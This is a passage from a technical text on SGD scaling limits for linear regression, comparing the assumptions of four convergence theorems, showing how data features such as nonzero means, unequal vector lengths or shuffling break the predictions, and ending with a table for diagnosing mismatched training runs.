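with $h_j$ the eigenvalues of the projected covariance. For small batches this becomes $\frac\eta B\sum_jh_j=2$, which is the familiar limit $\tau=2$ for data vectors of length 1. Normalized SGD thus drives itself to the largest noise strength at which training is stable. Beyond a finite ratio of $B$ to $d$, the largest eigenvalue sets the limit $\eta=2/h_{\max}$ instead, and larger batches no longer allow larger steps.

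In the noise-limited regime, doubling a small batch nearly doubles the step size, so training needs about half as many updates for almost the same total computation. Simulations across widths and batch sizes agreed with the predicted learning rates. Linearized residual networks on CIFAR-5M also showed the initial acceleration and its later breakdown.

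## Checking whether the data and the run satisfy the assumptions

Solving the Volterra equations numerically gives a smooth curve for any input, including data for which the curve is wrong. Four theorems give conditions under which the curve should match a real run. These conditions differ, so a data set can violate those of one theorem and satisfy those of another.

| | Paquette and colleagues, 2021 | Paquette and colleagues, 2022 | Fan and Wang | Nishiyama and Imaizumi |
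|---|---|---|---|---|
| process | SGD | SGD | SGD and stochastic gradient flow | stochastic gradient flow |
| data matrix $X$ | same distribution after any rotation of its rows or columns | bounds on the resolvent of $XX^\top$ | independent entries with bounded moments | independent entries, tails no heavier than Gaussian |
| sizes | $n/d\to\delta$ | each at most a fixed power of the other | $n/d\to\delta$ | $n/d\to\delta$ |
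| labels | linear rule plus noise | any labels that satisfy a resolvent bound | smooth function of $x^\top\theta^*$ and noise | smooth function of $x^\top\theta^*$, plus noise |
| starting weights | any fixed vector | zero, or spread over many coordinates | independent of $X$, may resemble $\theta^*$ | independent of $X$ |
| batches | uniformly random, small | uniformly random, one sample | uniformly random, small | Brownian noise instead of batches |
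| horizon | fixed number of epochs, $\tau<2$ | fixed number of epochs | fixed number of epochs | fixed rescaled time |

### Conditions on the data matrix

The cavity argument relies on the data entries being independent. Independence makes the sums in the argument nearly Gaussian, and it keeps the squared length of every data vector near 1 and the sum $\sum_i x_{ij}^2$ for every feature near $\delta$. The rigorous proofs rely on existing theorems on approximate message passing, which also assume independence.

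The moment conditions rule out entries that are occasionally very large. Features with a Laplace distribution, whose tails fall exponentially, satisfy the condition of Fan and Wang but not that of Nishiyama and Imaizumi. Rare binary features, such as the presence of an uncommon word in a document, can fail both. Suppose a feature is nonzero in one sample out of 1,000, with $d=10{,}000$ and $n=20{,}000$. After scaling to variance $1/d$, its nonzero entries have size about 0.32, so each accounts for about a tenth of a sample's typical squared length. The feature occurs in about 20 samples, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, so $\sum_i x_{ij}^2$ varies by about 22 percent across such features. This sum determines how strongly the data pull on weight $j$, and the equations assume that pull is the same for every weight.

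For one-pass SGD, *Universality of high-dimensional scaling limits of stochastic gradient descent* (2025) shows that non-Gaussian features with independent entries give the same limit as Gaussian ones. It assumes that the starting and true weights are spread over many coordinates, and the key step is proving that SGD keeps the weights spread out for a number of updates proportional to $d$. This condition matters, for example, when the features are $\pm1/\sqrt d$ and only one true weight is nonzero, because the noiseless labels then take only two values and are far from Gaussian. The one-pass equation for the squared loss still holds in this case, since it uses only averages of squares, but predictions about the distribution of residuals do not.

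The 2021 theorem assumes invariance under rotations instead of independence. Invariance under rotations of the samples delocalizes the singular vectors, which the eigenvalue derivation requires. Invariance under rotations of the features makes the direction of the starting error irrelevant, so the theorem allows any fixed starting vector.

The 2022 theorem replaces the invariance assumption with weaker bounds on the resolvent $(z-XX^\top)^{-1}$, for complex $z$ on a curve around the eigenvalues. The resolvent has one row and one column per sample. Its off-diagonal entries must be small, so that no two samples are strongly linked. Its diagonal entries must be nearly equal, so that every sample contributes similarly to every direction. The resolvent times the label vector must have no large entry, so that a few samples do not dominate the labels. The bounds on all three must shrink at least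 as fast as a small power of $1/n$.

The curve passes through $z=-\frac12$, where the diagonal condition has a familiar meaning. Up to a constant, each diagonal entry there is one minus the ridge leverage score

$$h_i = x_i^\top\big(X^\top X+\tfrac12 I\big)^{-1}x_i ,$$

which measures how strongly sample $i$ determines its own fitted value. All $n$ scores must therefore be close to one another. With independent features and $\delta=4$, each is about 0.22. Computing them takes one matrix inversion, so this part of the assumption is easy to check. Equal scores are necessary for the theorem but do not guarantee the other bounds.

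For random data with a general feature covariance, the 2022 paper also gives two conditions that are easier to interpret. The number of samples must be at most a constant multiple of $d$, and the largest covariance eigenvalue must account for at most a share of order $1/\sqrt d$ of the total variance. The power-law spectrum $\lambda_j=j^{-1.5}$ violates the second condition because its first direction accounts for 38 percent of the variance.

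### Features with a nonzero mean

One dominant eigenvalue is easy to create by accident, by forgetting to subtract the mean of each feature. Take features that come out of a ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers by zero. For a standard Gaussian input, its output has mean $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$ and mean square $\frac12$. After scaling to squared length 1, two unrelated data vectors then have inner product

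$$\frac{1/(2\pi)}{1/2} = \frac1\pi \approx 0.32$$

instead of nearly zero. Every sample in a batch pushes the weights along the shared mean direction, and the pushes add up. One update multiplies the error in that direction by about $1-\eta/\pi$, so training is unstable for $\eta>2\pi$. With batches of 20 this limits $\tau$ to 0.31. At $\tau=1$ the error in the mean direction grows more than fivefold with every update, although the Volterra equation for independent features predicts a stable run.

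Both papers by Paquette and colleagues exclude this case by bounding the largest eigenvalue. Their simulations also shift the ReLU so that its mean is zero. In practice, subtracting each feature's average is enough.

### Labels and starting weights

The labels must depend on the data only through the rule that generates them, and the starting weights must be independent of the training data. Otherwise, even at $t=0$, the field on a sample, $\sum_j x_{ij}v_j$, is not Gaussian with the variance used in the equations.

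Resuming from a checkpoint trained on the same data breaks this condition because the starting weights already depend on the data. For example, gradient flow at $\delta=2$ and $\sigma^2=0.25$ converges to a test loss of 0.5 and a training loss of 0.125. Treating the converged weights as a new start, with the right distance from $\theta^*$ but independent of the data, would predict that both losses start at 0.5, which is four times the true training loss. Solving the equations from the original start avoids this error, with a time-dependent $\tau(t)$ if the learning rate has changed. Weights trained on a separate data set don't cause this problem, and Fan and Wang's theorem explicitly allows a start that already overlaps with $\theta^*$. A less obvious violation is choosing features by their correlation with the training labels, which makes $X$ depend on the label noise, so the noise no longer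 averages out as the equations assume.

Very large labels cause a different failure. Suppose one mislabelled sample supplies half of an initial training loss of 1, with $\delta=4$ and $\tau=0.5$. Its squared residual is $n/2$, and its first visit changes the weights so much that the excess test loss jumps by

$$\frac{\tau^2r_i^2}{d} = \frac{0.25\times 2d}{d} = 0.5$$

in a single update. The time of this visit is random, and in 37 percent of runs it does not happen during the first epoch. No increase in $d$ makes these runs agree. The 2021 theorem therefore requires noise in which no single entry dominates, and light-tailed noise, such as Gaussian or uniform noise, satisfies this.

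### Shuffled data

All three theorems for SGD assume that each batch is drawn uniformly at random. If a library shuffles the data instead, the times at which SGD uses a given sample no longer form a Poisson process.

During the first epoch the shuffled case is simpler than the random one. No sample has come up twice, so this is exactly one-pass SGD, and the one-pass formula gives the test loss. To get the training loss at the end of the epoch, take a sample whose visit came a time $u$ before the end $T$. Write $f$ for the Gaussian field on the sample minus its label noise. The visit removed the fraction $\tau$ of the error, and later updates have undone all but $e^{-u}$ of the correction:

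$$r(T) = f(T)-\tau e^{-u}f(T-u).$$

Squaring this and averaging over $u$ between 0 and $T$ gives the training loss. For the example with $\delta=4$, $\tau=1$, $\rho^2=1$ and $\sigma^2=0.25$, the losses after one epoch are:

| | test loss | training loss |
|---|---|---|
| batches drawn at random | 0.540 | 0.402 |
| shuffled data | 0.514 | 0.388 |

The gap is small but visible on a plot, and it appears in the first epoch, when people are most likely to be checking a program.

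There is no comparably simple formula for later epochs. Every sample is visited exactly $E$ times in $E$ epochs, so the visits are more regular than under random sampling. If an epoch is short in rescaled time, $\tau\delta\ll1$, irregularities in the visit times largely cancel before their effect on the weights decays, and the final loss should lie below the prediction. If $\tau\delta$ is large, most sampling noise decays within an epoch, so the order matters less. A run meant to test the theory should draw each batch at random from the full dataset.

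### Long runs and sudden changes of the learning rate

The theorems assume a fixed number of epochs as $n$ and $d$ grow. They also control the absolute gap between a loss and its limit, which is not very informative once the loss is tiny. With noiseless labels, $\delta=4$ and $\tau=1$, the training loss is 0.00014 after three epochs. For $d=2{,}000$, fluctuations of order $1/\sqrt d$ are about 0.02, so a bound of that size is more than 100 times the loss and barely constrains it.

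Actual runs do better than the bound. In the one-pass case without label noise, each update changes the loss in proportion to its current size, so the random changes accumulate in the logarithm of the loss. The standard deviation of $\ln e$ after time $t$ is about

$$(2-\tau)\sqrt{\frac{2\tau t}{d}} .$$

For $d=2{,}000$ and $\tau=1$, the relative spread of the loss across runs is 11 percent at $t=12$. This spread grows slowly, so the runs move apart on a logarithmic plot even though they converge on a linear one. With noisy labels, both the loss and the spread level off.

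The case $\delta=1$ gives another reason to fix the horizon. There, the limiting test loss of gradient flow grows like $\sqrt t$ forever. In a finite problem the smallest eigenvalue is about $1/d^2$, so the growth stops when $t$ reaches about $d^2$. Practical runs are too short to reach that time unless $d$ is small.

The theorems also require the learning rate to change continuously over the epochs, and Fan and Wang's version requires its rate of change to be bounded. A sudden tenfold cut violates both conditions. The theorems do hold if a steep but continuous ramp lasting a hundredth of an epoch replaces the cut, and this barely changes the predicted curve. It is therefore safe to put the jump directly into $\tau(s)$ in the Volterra equation.

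### Data vectors of unequal length

Real data sets often contain vectors of very different lengths, such as those for long and short documents or bright and dark images. The covariance matrix does not show this. For example, suppose each data vector is $x_i=s_ig_i$, where $g_i$ has independent entries of variance $1/d$ and $s_i^2$ is 0 or 2 with equal probability. Since $s_i^2$ averages 1, every feature still has variance $1/d$ and no two features are correlated.

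In one-pass SGD the residual on a fresh sample is $r=s\,g^\top v-z$, and the change of the excess loss involves two averages:

$$\mathbb E[r\,x^\top v] = \mathbb E[s^2]\,e = e,\qquad \mathbb E[r^2\|x\|^2] = \mathbb E[s^4]\,e+\sigma^2 .$$

The covariance fixes the first but not the second, which contains the fourth moment of the length. Hence

$$\frac{de}{dt} = -2e+\tau\big(\mathbb E[s^4]\,e+\sigma^2\big),$$

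and training is stable only for

$$\tau<\frac{2}{\mathbb E[s^4]} = 1 ,$$

half the usual limit. The blank samples do nothing. Each of the others has squared length 2, so a visit removes the fraction $2\tau$ of its error and overshoots by the full amount at $\tau=1$.

*Exact Tail Laws for Nonlinear SGD with Infinite-Variance Gradients* (2026) does a similar calculation, using the matrix $\mathbb E[\|x\|^2xx^\top]$ to compute the mean squared effect of one update. Its data are points on a sphere stretched by a covariance matrix, and the update shrinks every error vector on average if the step size is below 0.1263 at $d=10$ and 0.01325 at $d=100$. If the average and largest eigenvalues of the covariance are the same at both dimensions, these thresholds imply that they are 1.5 and 2, so the limit on $\tau$ is about 1.89 at $d=10$ and 1.99 at $d=100$. The limit approaches the usual value of 2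 as $d$ grows only because the lengths $\|x\|$ stop varying. Multiplying each data point by an independent random factor $s$ would multiply the matrix by $\mathbb E[s^4]$ and lower the limit at every $d$.

The example violates a condition of each theorem:

- The entries within a row are uncorrelated but not independent. If $g_i$ is Gaussian, the squares of two entries in the same row have correlation 0.2.
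- Rotating the samples changes the distribution of $X$, because it mixes blank rows with long ones.
- In the 2022 paper, rows must have the quadratic concentration property: $x^\top Wx$ has to stay close to its mean for every fixed matrix $W$ of norm 1. If $W$ is the identity, this quantity is the squared length, whose mean is 1 but which is always 0 or 2.
- The leverage scores at $\delta=4$ are 0 for half the samples and 0.41 for the rest, instead of 0.22 for all.

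The eigenvalue derivation fails where it replaces a weighted average of squared residuals with $L$. Every direction with a positive eigenvalue involves only the long samples. Without label noise, these samples have a mean squared residual of $2L$, so the true memory kernel is twice as large as the formula gives. Using the measured eigenvalues of $S$ does not correct this, because the error comes from the averaging step.

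For multi-pass SGD, one can still solve this example exactly by discarding the blank samples and rescaling the rest to length 1. The remaining problem satisfies all the conditions, with $\delta$ halved, $\tau$ and $\rho^2$ doubled, and $t$ and $\sigma^2$ unchanged. The table compares the final losses with those the usual equations predict at $\delta=4$ and $\sigma^2=0.25$.

| $\tau$ | training loss, predicted | training loss, actual | test loss, predicted | test loss, actual |
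|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.234 | 0.229 | 0.380 | 0.417 |
| 0.8 | 0.313 | 0.438 | 0.458 | 0.625 |
| 0.95 | 0.357 | 1.375 | 0.503 | 1.563 |
| 1 | 0.375 | grows without limit | 0.521 | grows without limit |

At the smallest step size the training loss looks right, so a test at one cautious learning rate would miss the problem.

For a general distribution of lengths with $\mathbb E[s^2]=1$, the one-pass limit is $2/(1+V)$, where $V$ is the variance of $s^2$. If $s^2$ has a standard deviation of 0.5, the limit falls to 1.6. With very few samples per feature, the data vectors are nearly orthogonal and each residual evolves on its own, so the longest vector sets the limit, $2/\max s^2$. Between these extremes the limit depends on $\delta$. Strongly correlated features also produce unequal lengths. For Gaussian features with $\lambda_j=j^{-1.5}$, the variance is $V=0.35$, and the one-pass formula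 gives a largest step size of $\eta=0.57$ for single-sample batches. This is close to the exact one-pass limit of 0.52, while the Volterra equation gives 0.77.

The cavity argument itself extends to unequal lengths. The process for the residual of a sample with length factor $s$ becomes

$$r(t) = s\,\omega(t)-z-\frac{s^2}{\delta}\int_0^t\chi_v(t,u)\,r(u)\,dZ(u),$$

and the averages then run over $s$ as well. None of the four theorems covers this version.

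### Tests on simulated and real data

In 2021, Paquette and colleagues ran simulations with $n=1{,}000$, $d/n=1.2$ and noiseless labels to compare the Volterra equation with three other models of SGD, namely stochastic gradient flow, streaming SGD, and a diffusion whose noise has the same strength in all directions and at all times. Stochastic gradient flow fitted well only at small step sizes. On Gaussian features, the Volterra curve matched the SGD runs at every step size, while streaming SGD and the constant-noise diffusion were visibly wrong at all of them.

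The constant-noise and streaming models fail for simple reasons. SGD's noise vanishes once it has fitted the data, but the constant-noise model keeps perturbing the weights. A finite training set also creates directions in which SGD converges slowly, and streaming SGD has no such directions. At $\delta=1/1.2$ the smallest nonzero eigenvalue is 0.009, and for small steps the training loss at $t=5$ is still $0.007\rho^2$, compared with $0.00005\rho^2$ in the streaming model.

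The comparison favored the constant-noise diffusion, because the researchers tuned its strength to give the closest fit. The main text gives $d/n=1.2$ and a noise variance of 0.01, but the appendix gives 1.5 and 0.1 for the same set-up. Further plots at $d/n=0.8$ and 1.6 show similar results, so the conclusion does not depend on which values are right.

The Volterra curve fitted equally well on the one-hidden-layer features, which are not rotation invariant. Their entries are not independent either, because the features come from multiplying a Gaussian data matrix by a Gaussian weight matrix and applying a shifted ReLU to each entry. The 2022 paper later explained part of this success by proving that such features satisfy its resolvent conditions when the underlying data are Gaussian.

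Paquette and colleagues (2022) simulated SGD on Gaussian problems of increasing size with $n=0.9d$, starting from random weights with four times the variance of the true weights. Even for large $n$, the test loss varied more between runs than the training loss did, but at the largest size a single run still followed the predicted test loss.

Another test used 2,000 random ReLU features computed from 4,000 MNIST digits. The model was trained once at each of several learning rates, with a small ridge penalty. The predicted curves matched both the training loss and the loss on the MNIST test images. The paper's theorem for random features assumes Gaussian inputs and labels from a linear rule, and the MNIST data satisfy neither assumption. Its general theorem would apply if the feature matrix and labels met the resolvent bounds, but the paper does not report whether they do. The agreement is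 therefore evidence that the equations work beyond their proven range, for one data set and one kind of feature.

A larger simulation stayed closer to the theory, and its test losses agreed well with the limiting curves. It used Gaussian data with 4,000 inputs, 8,000 random ReLU features and 4,800 samples, without label noise or a ridge penalty. At a step size of 1.5, smaller versions of the same problem deviated most in the middle of training.

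| Test | $n$ and $d$ | Fit | Covered by a theorem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian features, 2021 | 1,000 and 1,200 | overlaps SGD at every step size | yes |
| one-hidden-layer features, 2021 | 1,000 and 1,200 | overlaps SGD at every step size | not by the 2021 theorem |
| Gaussian features with ridge, 2022 | growing, $n=0.9d$ | band narrows onto the curve | yes |
| random features of MNIST, 2022 | 4,000 and 2,000 | matches single runs | not shown |
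| random features of Gaussian data, 2022 | 4,800 and 8,000 | good, worst at mid-training for smaller $n$ | yes, apart from the missing ridge penalty |

These tests and Fan and Wang's run at $n=8{,}000$ and $d=10{,}000$ suggest that about a thousand samples and features are enough for a good prediction. The evidence for real data is limited, since MNIST is the only real data set in these tests and its raw pixels were first passed through random features.

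### Finding the cause of a mismatch

Before comparing whole curves, one can check the learning rate, the loss convention and the data scaling with single-sample updates. The ratio of the sample's residual after the step to its residual before should be $1-\tau\|x_i\|^2$, which is close to $1-\tau$ when the vectors have squared length close to 1. A ratio near $1-2\tau$ for every sample suggests that the library's loss lacks the factor $\frac12$. A ratio that varies strongly between samples suggests that the vectors have unequal lengths.

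When runs disagree, it helps to repeat training on the same data with new random batches, and then on new data with the same settings. The spread among the first set of runs comes only from batch sampling, while the spread among the second also includes differences between training sets. Both spreads should fall by a factor of about 1.4 when $n$ and $d$ double.

| What the run shows | Likely cause | Check |
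|---|---|---|
| diverges within a few updates | features with a nonzero mean, or one dominant eigenvalue | compute the average inner product of different data vectors; keep $\eta$ times the largest eigenvalue of $\frac1nX^\top X$ below 2 |
| diverges although $\tau<2$, more slowly | data vectors of unequal length | compute the variance $V$ of the squared lengths, scaled to mean 1, and compare $\tau$ with $2/(1+V)$ |
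| diverges at half the expected learning rate | missing factor $\frac12$ in the loss | measure the residual ratio on one sample |
| test loss below the prediction in the first epoch | shuffled data instead of random batches | compare with the one-pass formula, or draw batches at random |
| final losses too high, and worse at larger $\tau$ | unequal lengths | plot the leverage scores $h_i$; they should nearly coincide |
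| final losses wrong even at very small $\tau$ | wrong $\sigma^2$, or labels that the linear model cannot represent | refit $\sigma^2$ by least squares and compare with held-out loss |
| training loss wrong from the first step | starting weights or feature choice depend on the training data | restart from zero and choose features on separate data |
| slower than predicted throughout | correlated features | replace the Marchenko–Pastur distribution by the eigenvalues of $S$ |
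| wide spread that shrinks as $n$ and $d$ grow | problem too small for the limit | double both sizes and look for a factor of 1.4 |
| wide spread that does not shrink, with sudden jumps | a few samples with huge labels or lengths | compute the share of the loss from the largest 1 percent of residuals |
| spread that appears only late, on a logarithmic plot | random changes accumulating in a loss close to zero | compare with $(2-\tau)\sqrt{2\tau t/d}$, or plot on a linear scale |
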